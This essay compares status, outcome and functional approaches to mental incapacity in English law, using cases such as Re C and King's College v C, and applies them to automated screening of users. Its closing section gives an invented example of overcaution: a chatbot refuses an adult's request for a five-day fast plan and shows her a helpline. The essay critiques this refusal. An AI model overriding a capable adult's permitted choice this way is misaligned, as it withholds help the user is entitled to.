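# Status, outcome and functional approaches to incapacity in automated screening of users

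## Legal incapacity and the three ways of finding it

In law, a person lacks capacity to make a decision when the law will not give effect to it. A court may refuse to uphold a will signed by someone with advanced dementia, and a hospital may treat a delirious patient who refuses treatment. Judges, doctors and legislators determine who lacks capacity in three ways. Under the status approach, they infer incapacity from a category the person belongs to, such as an age group or a diagnosis, without assessing what the individual can do. Under the outcome approach, they infer it from the content or consequences of the decision. Under the functional approach, they find incapacity only by examining the person's ability to make the particular decision.

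Doctors, solicitors and judges mostly apply these methods to one person at a time. Some online services now run an automated check on every account and restrict users who seem to be children, to have an addiction or to be in distress. A service that does this still needs a basis for inferring that a user should not have the final word, and it can use the same three methods, although it holds no hearing and changes nobody's legal position.

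### What a finding of incapacity does

A finding of incapacity moves authority over a decision from the person to someone else. In medicine, for example, a surgeon who operates on a capable adult without consent normally commits a battery, even if the operation does the patient good. If the patient cannot decide, the doctors must treat the patient in whatever way they judge to be in his or her best interests. Lord Donaldson stated that duty in Re T, a 1992 Court of Appeal decision about a refused blood transfusion. *The Right to Choose* (1994), a case comment in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, quotes his summary of the principles.

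For some decisions, a finding of incapacity removes a person's authority to choose without giving it to anyone else. In England and Wales, for example, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows no one to consent to sexual relations on another person's behalf. Lady Hale made this point in *R v C* (2009), a House of Lords criminal appeal about a woman's ability to refuse.

"Capacity" has two meanings here. Legal capacity is the law's recognition that a person can hold rights and make binding decisions. Mental capacity is the ability to make a given decision at a given time. The Law Commission, the public body that recommends law reform for England and Wales, warned in its consultation paper *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making* (1991) that the two often do not coincide. Its examples include the legal incapacity that English law once placed on married women, which had nothing to do with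 what they could understand. Under the Lunacy Act 1890, certain detained patients lost control of their property without any inquiry into whether they could manage it. The Commission also gave a modern example, the test for compulsory admission to hospital, which could apply to people who fully understood what they were deciding but whose disorder was serious enough that others thought it right to take the decision away.

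Modern capacity law mostly ties legal capacity to mental capacity, so that a person loses legal power over a decision because he or she lacks the mental ability to make it. This link is disputed. In 2014, the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities argued that denying legal capacity because of real or perceived deficits in mental capacity is discriminatory. Boyle's *Is the Wisdom of a Person's Decision Relevant to Their Capacity* cites a review which found that all the law reform bodies in the English-speaking world that had considered the committee's position declined to adopt it and kept some form of substitute decision-making with a capacity test.

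Under the presumption of capacity, the law treats an adult as able to decide until someone shows otherwise. The burden of proof therefore lies on whoever claims that the person cannot decide. In the Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), the judge said that a capable adult may refuse treatment, whether or not the refusal is wise, and need not justify it to anyone. Lord Donaldson had already said that the reasons for a refusal might be irrational, unknown or non-existent.

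The presumption of capacity can be rebutted by temporary conditions as well as permanent ones. Lord Donaldson's list of causes included confusion, shock, fatigue, pain and drugs. He also thought that a more serious refusal required greater capacity, so someone might have the capacity to refuse a minor procedure but not a life-saving one. He based the presumption on the patient being an adult. So although this area of law has mostly moved away from the status approach, age, which is a status, still determines who is presumed to have capacity.

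### Where the three approaches come from

The analysis began in American writing on medical consent. In a 1977 study, Roth, Meisel and Lidz identified five tests that clinicians and courts used to decide whether a patient was competent to consent to treatment. As the Law Commission summarised them, the tests were whether the patient expressed a choice, whether the choice had a reasonable outcome, whether the reasons for it were rational, whether the patient was able to understand the relevant information, and whether the patient actually understood it. The second test is the outcome approach, and the last two are early forms of the functional approach, but none of the five is based on status. Roth and his colleagues compared looking for a single correct test to searching for the Holy Grail, and did not expect the list to be reduced to one.

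The Law Commission's paper cites two American sources for the division into status, outcome and function. They are *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), a report by a presidential commission on medical ethics, and a later book on malpractice. The presidential commission thought professionals should be alert to possible incapacity when a patient belongs to a group whose members often cannot decide for themselves, or makes a highly idiosyncratic choice, but that neither fact settles the matter. The Law Commission agreed that status and outcome might be useful indicators, but thought an assessor who relied on them alone would take too little account of the person's own values. It also conceded that both approaches were probably common in everyday practice, whatever the law required.

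According to its *Mental Incapacity* project page, the Law Commission took up the subject because a number of outside bodies had complained about the state of the law and the case Re F had drawn public attention in 1989 to a gap in it. English law had no procedure by which anyone, even a court, could make a medical decision for an adult who was unable to make it. Any reform that filled the gap would need a test for which adults it covered.

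The Commission's final report, *Mental Incapacity* (Report 231, 1995), rejected two of the three approaches. Lady Hale quoted its reasons in the House of Lords. The status approach was "quite out of tune" with the aim of letting people take every decision they are able to take. The outcome approach "penalises individuality and demands conformity". That left the functional approach, which also had the advantage of allowing for people who can make some decisions but not others, or who can decide only on some days. Lady Hale had been one of the Law Commissioners, as Brenda Hoggett, and the Legal Action Group, a legal charity and publisher, describes her as an important driver of the reform.

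Parliament enacted the scheme as the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which came into force in 2007. The statutory test is whether a person can understand, retain, and use or weigh the relevant information, and communicate a decision. It is not purely functional, because the inability must also result from an impairment of, or a disturbance in, the functioning of the mind or brain. The Small Places' *What is mental capacity?* (2011), a set of notes on a blog about capacity law, recounts the debate over this requirement. Opponents said that it stigmatised people and might encourage assessors to reason from status. The Commission kept it because it feared that a functional test alone would catch large numbers of people who merely make unusual or unwise decisions. The English test therefore still requires that a person fall into a category, though this is not sufficient to establish incapacity.

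### Re C: one refusal under three approaches

Re C, the case that lawyers most often cite for the functional approach, predates the 2005 Act. It concerned a man of 68 with chronic paranoid schizophrenia. He had lived for almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, after the authorities moved him there from prison during a seven-year sentence for stabbing a woman. In September 1993 he developed gangrene in his foot. The surgeon at a local hospital believed that he would die very soon unless his leg was amputated below the knee, and put his chances of survival with more conservative treatment at 15 per cent at best. C said that he would "rather die with two feet than live with one".

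He did agree to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, and the immediate danger passed. But the hospital would not rule out amputating the leg later, so C asked the High Court for an injunction.

A status approach would decide C's case by his diagnosis alone. He had a severe, long-standing mental illness with persecutory delusions, and he lived in a secure hospital because of it. If patients with that diagnosis cannot refuse treatment, then C could not refuse it, and there was no need to ask him about his foot.

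Under the outcome approach, C would also be found incapable, at least on the surgeon's first figures. He was accepting an 85 per cent chance of death to keep his leg, which most people would call a bad decision. By the time of the hearing, the risk of keeping the leg had fallen. The gangrene might return and threaten his life again, but the amputation itself carried a 15 per cent risk of death. C's own psychiatrist had set out to assess how he made his decision, and she firmly believed that he was incapable of making it. *The Right to Choose* recounts that Mr Justice Thorpe discounted her opinion partly because nobody had told her that the risk had fallen. He thought that the outcome she expected, C's imminent death, had influenced her view of his ability.

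Thorpe J asked whether C could do what the decision required. According to The Independent's *Law Report* on the case, he divided the task into three stages: taking in and retaining the treatment information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. He was satisfied that C had understood and retained the information, that "in his own way he believes it", and that he had reached a clear choice. C had delusions, including that he was a great doctor, but the judge found no direct link between his persecutory delusions and his refusal. He granted the injunction, which covered both present and future attempts to amputate.

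The decision was close. The outside expert whose evidence Thorpe J preferred thought that C's illness had reduced his capacity, and that C could take in what the doctors told him but did not really believe it and could not evaluate it. A judge who required C to prove his own competence could well have ruled against him on that evidence. Thorpe J held that no one had established that C did *not* sufficiently understand the treatment, so the presumption of capacity stood. The burden of proof may have mattered as much to the result as the three stages did.

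Mr B, the 73-year-old patient in the Wye Valley case, also had paranoid schizophrenia and was also refusing an amputation without which his doctors expected him to die, possibly within days. But his illness did deprive him of the capacity to decide, as Law & Religion UK's *Can a patient who lacks capacity refuse medical treatment?* (2015) reports. An assessor who looked only at the diagnosis, or only at the refusal of a life-saving operation, would have had to reach the same conclusion about both men. The courts reached different conclusions because they examined each man's ability to make his own decision.

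### Restrictions, screening and overrides

*The Right to Choose* counted Re C as the only one in the run of English cases since Re F in which the presumption of capacity had survived. It explained, sensibly, that such cases come to court only if someone already has a compelling reason to doubt the patient. By contrast, screening, as the term is used here, applies one automated test to every user, with no prior reason to doubt any of them. The test usually relies on a classifier, a model that turns signals about a user (such as when they are active, what they type and how much they deposit) into a score for belonging to a category. OpenAI, for instance, uses one to predict which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18.

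Most of the limits users meet have nothing to do with incapacity. A bank that caps everyone's daily cash withdrawals has not judged any customer's ability to handle money. A chatbot's refusal to tell anyone how to make a nerve agent is meant to protect other people. Even a limit on a single account may be due to an unpaid bill or suspected fraud. These are ordinary product restrictions, and users can object to them as annoying or unfair without raising any question of capacity.

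An override replaces or blocks a user's choice for the user's own good, as when a betting company refuses a deposit because it thinks the customer is addicted. This does not affect the customer's legal capacity, because the company controls only its own product. The customer can still make contracts and can take the same money to a competitor. But in both an override and a finding of incapacity, someone concludes that a particular person should not have the final say over a decision about his or her own interests.

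Some cases fall awkwardly in between. A company that excludes children because a statute requires it to may have no view about what any particular child can understand. The legislature has made the judgement by category, and the company only identifies who belongs to that category.

One way to identify the approach behind a restriction is to ask what would lift it. If proof of age is enough, the restriction rests on status. If the user could continue by requesting something else or staking less, it rests on outcome. If the user would first have to show that they understood the decision and could weigh it, the restriction rests on ability, as the ruling in Re C did. Services rarely describe their systems in these terms, so the approach has to be inferred from how a system judges all its users.

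## Incapacity inferred from a category

The status approach places a person in a category and applies a general belief about its members, without requiring anyone to check whether the belief is true of that person. The Law Commission mentioned age, place of residence and diagnosis as typical categories. Its example of a bad rule was that no patient on a long-stay geriatric ward is competent to make a will. A solicitor who followed this rule would need to find out only where the client was living, not whether she knew what she owned and whom she wanted to leave it to.

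### How much a status takes away

One of the oldest English examples is the Crown's power over people of unsound mind, which a statute recognised in the late thirteenth or early fourteenth century. Before the Crown could use this power, a jury had to find that the person was an "idiot", of unsound mind since birth, or a "lunatic", who had lost his reason later. According to the Law Commission, the finding seems to have removed all the person's legal rights except the right to make a will, if he was capable of making one. *Legal capacity in international human rights law* (Lewis, 2015) describes the same pattern in the history of disability law, where a psychiatric or cognitive diagnosis was the basis for removing legal capacity entirely. Someone who could not have understood the purchase of a flat also lost the power to make a bank deposit or pay a telephone bill.

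A status usually lasts as long as the person stays in the category. Under the Lunacy Act 1890, certain detained patients automatically lost control of their property, whether or not they could manage money, and this continued until the Mental Health Act 1959. A married woman's incapacity began on her wedding day and ended if she was widowed.

A functional test can also produce a status from which incapacity then follows. In 1991 the Court of Protection, which then dealt only with property and financial affairs, took charge of people whom it found incapable of managing theirs. After that one examination, the person was the court's patient and legally incapable of every transaction involving his property, including those he could have handled. The one exception was, again, a will. He could escape a contract that conflicted with the court's powers even if he had understood it and the other party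 did not know the court was involved.

A status rule can apply to a single activity. The Juries Act 1974 made many people with mental disorders ineligible for jury service but did not affect their other legal powers. It was still a status rule, because no one asked whether a particular person could follow a trial.

### The case for a rule that does not ask

The Law Commission rejected the status approach as a general test of capacity, but it accepted that a category can be convenient where the law needs a fairly arbitrary rule of thumb. Its example was the rule that nobody under 18 is competent to vote.

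The alternative would be to test people. Under the common law, when a voter's mental capacity was in doubt, the presiding officer at the polling station decided whether the voter could, at that moment, tell the candidates apart and answer the statutory questions satisfactorily. If officers had to test every teenager who wanted to vote, nobody would know before polling day who could vote, and a losing candidate could dispute the result by disputing the voters' abilities. With an age limit, everyone knows years ahead when they will be able to vote.

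An age limit is also cheap to apply, since an official only has to read a date of birth. When the Law Commission discussed the court declarations that hospitals sought after Re F, it thought that using such a slow and expensive process for most everyday decisions would be ridiculous. Asking a few questions at a polling station would cost far less than a court hearing, but officials would have to ask a great many people.

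The age limit on voting treats all 17-year-olds alike, so a confident, articulate one has no advantage over a shy one. It also spares them questions about their politics, which an official could hardly avoid when testing whether someone can choose between candidates. Because the limit leaves officials no discretion, they cannot turn away people they expect to vote for the other side.

Individual assessments can be biased. The Law Commission cited American and Australian research suggesting that doctors' images of mentally disordered people influenced their judgements of what those people could do, and that doctors were more likely to find patients competent if they agreed to treatment than if they refused it. The Commission also doubted whether all assessors were applying the same threshold. A fixed category removes this kind of bias from individual cases, but the choice of category can still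 be biased. Judges and legislators who kept married women from making contracts put their prejudice into the rule itself, so it affected these women even when the person applying it was not prejudiced.

Age is probably the strongest case for the status approach. Most people can prove their age with a document, everyone is under 18 for the same length of time, and the restriction ends on a known date without anyone having to apply. A diagnosis is harder to establish, affects only some people, and may last for life.

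### Able members and unable outsiders

The jury rule shows how a category can exclude capable people and admit incapable ones. Its main provision covered anyone who had, or had once had, a mental illness or mental handicap and who because of it lived in a hospital or regularly saw a doctor for treatment. A woman who saw her doctor every month about well-controlled depression was therefore ineligible, however well she could have followed the evidence. She could have become eligible by giving up the treatment that kept her well. The rule did not automatically exclude a man with a severe mental handicap who lived in the community and had no regular treatment.

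The errors can be more serious than exclusion from a jury. The Sexual Offences Act 1956 made it an offence for a man to have intercourse with a woman who had a severe impairment of intelligence and social functioning, unless he had no reason to suspect the impairment. The offence was meant to protect these women from exploitation, but the Law Commission pointed out that some of them could give real consent and that the law gave it no effect. The men often had a mental handicap themselves and could face prosecution for a relationship that involved no exploitation.

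Age limits also lead to errors, some of which affect people over the limit. While a child with a severe mental disability was under 18, the High Court could make medical decisions for her in wardship. Once she turned 18, no court could consent for her, although her ability to decide had not changed. If she had grown up in foster care, neither her foster parents nor the local authority any longer had legal responsibility for her as an individual. The Law Commission thought it would be absurd for the law to use one test for sterilising a 17-year-old and another for sterilising an 18-year-old.

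By the end of the century, European governments had largely accepted these objections for adults. In 1999 the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe adopted a recommendation on the legal protection of incapable adults. Lewis reads it as rejecting both the status and the outcome approaches in favour of the functional one.

### Schauer's defence of generalisations

Any rule based on a category will misjudge somebody, but that alone does not make the rule unfair to that person. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalisations about groups in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). His defence depends on several claims, and an opponent of the status approach can accept some of them.

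*Generalizing Disability*, a review of Schauer's book in the *Michigan Law Review*, reports his view that classification is inevitable and can be desirable. Even a town that safety-tests every dog, instead of banning certain breeds, has generalised by deciding to test dogs and not cats. This seems right, but it does not justify any particular generalisation. In Re C, Thorpe J must have relied on general beliefs about what understanding looks like, yet he let C's own evidence decide the case.

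He also held that a generalisation can be sound even if it is false of many members of the group. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) illustrates the point with a Humane Society report on pit bulls, which made up about 1 per cent of American dogs but accounted for 20 of the 28 recorded deaths from dog bites between 1983 and 1987. On those figures, a pit bull was roughly 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone. But if there were at least 100,000 pit bulls in the country, at least 99.98 per cent of them killed nobody. Similarly, a diagnosis may be much more common among people who cannot make a decision than among people who can, even though most people with the diagnosis can make it.

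Many people believe it is morally wrong to rely on a generalisation about a group, even a statistically sound one. Schauer, quoted in Beeghly's *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018), replied that this belief "may not even be plausible". His examples include age limits for pilots and drivers, which few people would call immoral. But a pilot who has to retire at 60 loses a job without being told that he cannot make decisions about his own life. Someone wrongly found to lack capacity is told this, and other people are given a reason to discount what he says. So even if generalising is not wrong in itself, using a generalisation to find someone incapable needs a stronger justification than an age limit does.

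Finally, judging people one at a time costs money. Suppose that a category rule is wrong about 10 members in every 100, and that individual assessments are wrong about 4. Assessing all 100 people prevents 6 errors, and is worth doing if those errors would do more harm than the assessments cost. But the people harmed by the errors are not the ones who would pay for the assessments. In *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), which Eidelson (2020) discusses, a transit authority refused to employ anyone who was taking methadone, a treatment for opioid addiction. The US Supreme Court upheld the policy, while remarking that it was "probably unwise" not to consider applicants individually. The policy saved the authority the expense of assessing applicants, but denied jobs to some who could have done them.

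### Eidelson on treating people as individuals

Benjamin Eidelson, a legal scholar who works on discrimination, distinguishes two things people may mean when they ask to be treated as individuals. In the thin sense, they want someone to decide case by case, using detailed information. Eidelson thinks the value of this depends mainly on the resources the assessments take and the harm the errors do, a view close to Schauer's. In the thick sense, they want respect for their individuality. He first set out his account of this respect in philosophical work on discrimination in general, and in 2020 he used it to criticise arguments about race in American constitutional law. The account also applies quite naturally to capacity.

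He starts from the premise that people are individuals, in the sense that matters morally, because they are autonomous and shape their lives through their own choices. A status rule applies to everyone in a category without any check on which members can make their own decisions. A defender of the status approach could reply that capacity law deals with people who may lack autonomy, and that a rule cannot disrespect autonomy they do not have. That reply may be fair for the members who cannot decide, but it does not justify applying the rule to those who can.

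On Eidelson's account, respect for autonomy limits how we may judge people, and Beeghly sets out the limits as two conditions. We must give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how someone has shaped her own life, and our judgements about her choices must not disparage her ability to make them. Beeghly objects that "reasonably available" excuses too much. She imagines a bigot on a bus who passes a gay rights protest and silently thinks the worst of the protesters. He may meet the first condition because he cannot easily get off to find out about them, but his thought is plainly wrong. Institutions could exploit the same gap. A hospital that never asks its patients anything can always say it had no evidence about them. The first condition constrains the hospital only if "available" evidence includes what it could easily have learned by asking.

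Eidelson's remaining premise is that respect does not require anyone to ignore statistics or avoid generalising from experience. In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) says that respect requires recognising a morally important property that persons have. The philosopher Lawrence Blum is stricter, and suggests that all stereotyping involves the fault of failing to see someone as an individual. Beeghly has a good counterexample. A five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket goes up to someone in a uniform, expecting that a member of staff will help her. She has judged a stranger by his apparent group, and it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

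Eidelson therefore allows many of the generalisations that Schauer defends, but the status approach goes further than either example requires. Beeghly notes that a statistical expectation leaves open that the person will turn out differently. The child in the supermarket can find out that the person she approached is another shopper. A status rule treats a member of a category as unable to decide because most members are, whatever that member says. On this account, the geriatric ward rule is worse than the voting age. An elderly patient may have spent decades deciding whom she cares about and what she owes them, and the rule disregards that evidence. A 17-year-old has had far less time to produce such evidence and will be able to vote within a year.

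### A category as a reason to ask

Under the functional approach, an assessor may still treat membership of a category as a warning sign, as the President's Commission advised. For example, a solicitor visiting a client on a geriatric ward might ask a doctor to assess her before she makes a will. The ward is the reason for the assessment but does not determine the result, and if she passes, she can make her will. Under the status rule, she would be treated as incapable because she was on the ward, without any assessment.

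This is a large difference, but the client still has to wait, perhaps pay a fee, and answer personal questions, which someone her age living at home might not have to do. The reason for the assessment can also influence its outcome. A doctor who expects patients on that ward to be confused may interpret an ordinary memory lapse as confusion. The research on doctors' attitudes suggests that an assessor can complete every step of an individual assessment and still, in effect, decide by category.

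Some rules fall between the two. Members of the category lose the decision at once but can recover it by proving that they are able to make it. This reverses the burden of proof, which might have been enough to defeat C. It also leaves anyone who does not object where a status rule would have left them. The Law Commission similarly warned that if findings of incapacity were left to individual doctors, the issue might never be raised unless the patient actively objected.

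### Verified and predicted categories

All of this assumes the decision-maker knows who is in the category. In the historical cases, this was usually a matter of record. A register showed that a woman was married, and hospital staff knew whom they were detaining. The Crown needed a jury's finding before it could take over someone's property, and juries seem to have found people to be idiots only rarely, because the consequences were drastic.

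A predicted category is one assigned to a person from signals, without verification. Predicting the category adds an inference, because the decision-maker must first conclude that the person probably belongs to it, and then that he probably has the trait its members are supposed to have. In 1965 the management of Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, told its employees not to serve troublemakers. As Beeghly recounts, the employees took this to mean anyone who looked queer. They guessed customers' sexuality from their appearance, and their behaviour from that guess. A quiet gay customer would have been harmed by the second inference, and a straight customer who looked queer to the staff by both.

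A system that infers incapacity from a category can be wrong about both a user's membership and a member's incapacity, and these errors add up. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people it flags belong to the category, and that 70 per cent of members are unable to make the decision in question. If all the non-members can make it, 56 of the 100 are unable to decide. Restricting everyone flagged would be wrong for the other 44, of whom 24 are members who can decide and 20 are non-members. These figures are invented, and real error rates vary between systems. The calculation also assumes that flagged members are typical of the category, but the system's signals might pick out the least able or the most able.

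Inferring incapacity from a category can produce two errors, which call for different remedies. A member of the category who is able to decide needs someone to test that ability, or an exception to the rule. A person wrongly classified as a member can in principle correct the record. A passport may be enough to correct an error about age, but no document shows that a person is not addicted to gambling.

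## Incapacity inferred from the decision reached

The outcome approach infers incapacity from the decision itself, whatever category the person belongs to. According to the Law Commission's 1995 report, which Boyle quotes, an assessor using this approach may classify any decision as incompetent if it conflicts with conventional values, or simply because the assessor disagrees with it.

### Why the approach is circular

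Suppose a doctor thinks a patient should have an operation. If the patient agrees, the doctor treats him as capable and operates with his consent. If he refuses, the doctor takes the refusal as proof that he is incapable and operates in his best interests. The patient has the operation either way, so he is free to decide only while the doctor agrees with him.

Most assessors are more tolerant than this. A doctor may regard surgery, tablets and waiting as equally reasonable, and object only if the patient chooses something else. The patient is still limited to options the doctor accepts, which is what the Law Commission had in mind when it complained that the approach demands conformity. The outcome approach takes the right to refuse treatment away from the people to whom it matters most, those whose doctors think the refusal is wrong.

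The outcome approach also fails to protect some people who cannot decide. A confused patient who agrees to whatever the surgeon suggests has made a conventional choice, so nobody finds out that he did not understand it.

Defenders of this approach have included the Joint Ethico-Medical Committee. In its response to the Law Commission's draft Bill, it thought that in practice the best test of comprehension was whether the patient reached a rational decision, meaning one that a person of ordinary prudence might reach. The test is appealing because a decision is easier to observe than understanding. But the patient who nods would pass it, and a patient who understood everything but had unusual values might fail.

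### What "merely" rules out

Section 1(4) of the Mental Capacity Act forbids assessors to find a person incapable "merely because he makes an unwise decision". In a 2014 case, Peter Jackson J warned that judging capacity by whether a patient has accepted medical advice would "allow the tail of welfare to wag the dog of capacity".

Lawyers disagree about how much the section excludes. In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), MacDonald J held in the Court of Protection that the outcome of a decision is not relevant to whether the person had the capacity to make it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy, a website on this area of law, describes his summary of the principles as authoritative at the time. Boyle thinks he overstated the law. The cases MacDonald J cited establish only that an assessor cannot base a finding of incapacity on the outcome alone, and two well-known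 Court of Appeal decisions allowed outcomes some weight. In *Re T*, Lord Donaldson said that an unusual choice might tip the balance if there were already other reasons to doubt the patient's capacity. In *Re MB* (1997), Butler-Sloss LJ said that irrationality may be evidence of incompetence but does not in itself amount to it.

Boyle's reading fits the word "merely" better. Under section 2(3) of the Act, which uses the same word, nobody can establish a lack of capacity merely by reference to a person's age or appearance, or to a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. On this reading, Parliament treated both a diagnosis and a strange decision as warning signs, as the President's Commission had.

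### Outcomes as evidence

Boyle borrows an example from the philosopher Natalie Banner. A man waiting at traffic lights hears that a lorry is speeding towards him through the red lights. He seems to understand, then steps in front of it. He may have had a reason, but stepping out makes it more likely that he failed to use the information. His action is evidence of inability, but inability still means that he could not use what he knew.

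Suppose that doctors recommend a treatment to 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are unable to decide about it. If half of those 50 refuse, as do 10 per cent of the other 950, there are 120 refusals, 25 of them from patients who are unable to decide. A refusal therefore raises the chance of inability from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent, which seems a good reason to ask questions. But a doctor who overrode every refusal would be wrong about 95 of the 120 patients.

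The other 25 patients who cannot decide have accepted the treatment, and nobody may ever assess them. According to research cited by Boyle, doctors assess capacity when patients refuse treatment but assume it when they accept. Two people with identical abilities can therefore end up with different legal powers because only one made a choice that led to an assessment. This would happen even if a court excluded outcomes from its reasoning completely.

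An assessor should also be careful not to count a refusal twice. If a hospital assesses only patients who refuse treatment, the refusal no longer helps to distinguish patients who have capacity from those who lack it. Only new evidence, such as what a patient says about the treatment, can do that.

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Masterman-Lister v Brutton & Co* (2002) shows how hard it can be to judge ability from the decisions a person makes. Martin Masterman-Lister was 17 when he suffered a serious head injury in a motorcycle collision. In 1987 he settled his claim for £76,000. He later argued that he had been incapable of managing his affairs all along, which would have made the settlement invalid because no court had approved it. The trial judge ruled against him, and his appeal failed.

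The claimant's barrister said that the judge had looked at outcomes when he should have looked at ability, and that the claimant had made his decisions with close support from his parents. The evidence gave this some support. Shortly before the settlement, the claimant had written to his solicitor with three sensible questions about the offer, but his father testified to having largely dictated the letter. According to Kennedy LJ's judgment, someone who lacks capacity still lacks it even if he has made wise decisions, and what he has done is "relevant but not determinative". The passage follows a summary of the barrister's submissions, but Boyle notes that a later judge took it to be Kennedy LJ's own view.

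The barrister also relied on outcomes, pointing to entries in his client's diaries and other papers that he said showed incapacity. The claimant had spent £336.70 on a music centre for a girl, and had given the Vegan Society £500 after it wrote to him that it was in financial difficulty. When the police questioned him about a van burnt at an anti-hunt demonstration, he offered to pay any compensation. The barrister called this offer financially irresponsible, but Kennedy LJ thought it could have been a very sensible attempt to avoid a prosecution. Whether the gift to the Vegan Society was a bad decision depends mostly on what one thinks of veganism. One psychologist concluded from the diaries that the claimant had sufficient capacity, while another saw rigid thinking and poor judgement in them.

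### The refusal of dialysis

The patient in the King's College case, whom the judgment calls C, had built her life around her looks, men, money and a life that, in her word, "sparkles". In the year before the hearing she had breast cancer treatment and lost a long-term relationship, her business and her home. In September 2015 she took an overdose that damaged her liver and kidneys, and she then needed dialysis for four hours three times a week. In November one of her doctors put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85 to 95 per cent. If she stopped dialysis and they did not start working, she would probably die within five to ten days. She refused to continue, and the hospital asked the Court of Protection to declare that she lacked capacity.

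An assessor using the outcome approach could have inferred incapacity from C's decision, with little need for a hearing. The hospital, however, accepted that C could understand and retain the information and communicate a decision, but argued that she could not use or weigh her good prognosis. Two psychiatrists agreed with the hospital because C seemed to have closed her mind to the possibility of recovery. A third thought she could decide, but MacDonald J found significant shortcomings in his report.

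The judge compared what C had said about her prognosis with what her doctors had told her. On 2 November a doctor told her that nobody could predict how long recovery would take or how complete it would be. The next day she insisted that the time in which she might have recovered had passed. But she did not always deny that she might recover. On 10 November she told one psychiatrist that she had only "a tiny sliver of hope", and told another that she knew she could get better but did not want to.

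MacDonald J distinguished someone who cannot weigh a piece of information from someone who has weighed it and chosen to give it no weight. Only the first lacks capacity. He concluded that C was more likely to be the second. Her stated reasons for refusing included pain, exhaustion, a long-standing fear of spending the rest of her life on dialysis, and a wish not to grow old.

This distinction is hard to apply because both kinds of person make the same decision. Evidence about C's character helped the judge to apply it. Her daughters described someone who had never wanted to live at all costs, so her refusal was not surprising. The same refusal would have been stronger evidence that something had gone wrong if she had always wanted to live as long as possible. 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, a case note by a set of barristers, describes the judge as properly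 and sensitively examining C's entire personality to assess her capacity.

Not every patient could have produced such evidence. C had two daughters who could explain her values and weeks of medical notes recording what she said. Even so, MacDonald J called the case finely balanced and accepted that other interpretations of the evidence were reasonable. He was also concerned that one psychiatrist had set the test too high by expecting C to arrive at a "balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position". Few patients who accept dialysis have to show that they reached such a position.

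The judge said the hospital could still try to persuade her. C had died by April 2016, according to the case summary *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and Another*.

### Should riskier choices require more ability?

Lord Donaldson's view that a more serious refusal requires greater capacity is a version of what medical ethicists call the sliding scale, on which a person needs more ability to make a riskier choice. The law on gifts has a similar rule, which Kennedy LJ quoted from Re Beaney, a 1978 case about a donor with dementia. A low degree of understanding is enough for a gift that is trivial compared with the donor's other assets, but someone who gives away her only valuable asset needs as much understanding as she would to make a will.

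The second case may require more understanding because the decision is more complicated, since the donor has to consider everyone else who might have a claim on the property, or because a mistake would be more serious. In *Masterman-Lister*, counsel for the Official Solicitor, who represents people who cannot conduct their own litigation, argued that outside medical cases a court should consider only how complicated the decision is. He said it was not for the court to decide what is serious in someone else's life. Kennedy LJ agreed with this approach.

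The difference between complexity and risk matters in medicine because accepting a treatment and refusing it are usually about equally complicated. Under section 3(4) of the Mental Capacity Act, the relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or another, so a patient considering dialysis has to understand the same facts whether she accepts or refuses it. A standard based on complexity is therefore the same for both answers, while one based on risk requires more ability to refuse than to accept.

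Suppose that doctors could score ability out of 100, and that accepting dialysis required 40 and refusing it required 70. A patient who scored 55 would have the capacity to accept dialysis but not to refuse it. She would receive it whatever she said, which puts her in the same position as the patient whose doctor had already decided to operate. The sliding scale thus reintroduces the outcome approach, but only for people between the two thresholds. Anyone who scored 70 or more could refuse, however foolish the doctors thought the refusal.

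A defender can reply that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If a patient who cannot decide accepts dialysis, she gets the treatment her doctors would have chosen for her anyway. If she refuses and the doctors comply, she dies, so it makes sense to want more certainty before accepting a refusal.

Let *p* be the probability that the patient is able to decide, *A* the harm of overriding her if she is able, and *L* the harm of respecting her refusal if she is not. Respecting the refusal does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *L*/(*A* + *L*). If *L* is four times *A*, the doctors should be more than 80 per cent sure that she is able before respecting her refusal. If the harms are equal, they should be more than 50 per cent sure.

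This is a good argument for demanding stronger evidence of ability, but it does not show that refusing takes more ability than accepting. Overriding someone can also do great harm. To give C dialysis against her will, the doctors would have had to sedate her almost to unconsciousness for every session, with risks to her breathing and blood pressure, and possibly reinsert a tube into a large vein each time. Under the Act, whoever claims that a person lacks capacity must prove it on the balance of probabilities whatever the risk, even if the person may die. The sliding scale is easiest to defend as a rule about effort, under which doctors should investigate a dangerous refusal more thoroughly than a trivial one but apply the same test to both.

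### When software judges the request

An automated system takes the outcome approach when it classifies the content of a user's request and restricts the user because of what they chose. It may block the request, redirect the user, or escalate it to staff.

In an invented example, a woman of 40 asks a chatbot to plan a five-day water-only fast. A classifier gives her message a high score for self-harm or disordered eating, so the chatbot declines and shows her the number of an eating disorders helpline. It would have given her a plan for an overnight fast. Her ability to decide what to eat is the same in both cases, but the chatbot will only help her with a fast that the company would approve of.

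The request may well be evidence of a problem, as a refusal of dialysis is. But the same request could come from someone with anorexia, someone preparing for a religious fast, or someone whose doctor has agreed to monitor her. The classifier has only the user's words, whereas MacDonald J had evidence from C's daughters and weeks of notes about C. The classifier will also miss a woman with anorexia who asks only for low-calorie recipes.

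The company could answer that this is an ordinary product restriction, because it does not plan long fasts for anyone. But if its reason is that people should not be trusted with such a choice, it has overridden her choice because of what she chose.

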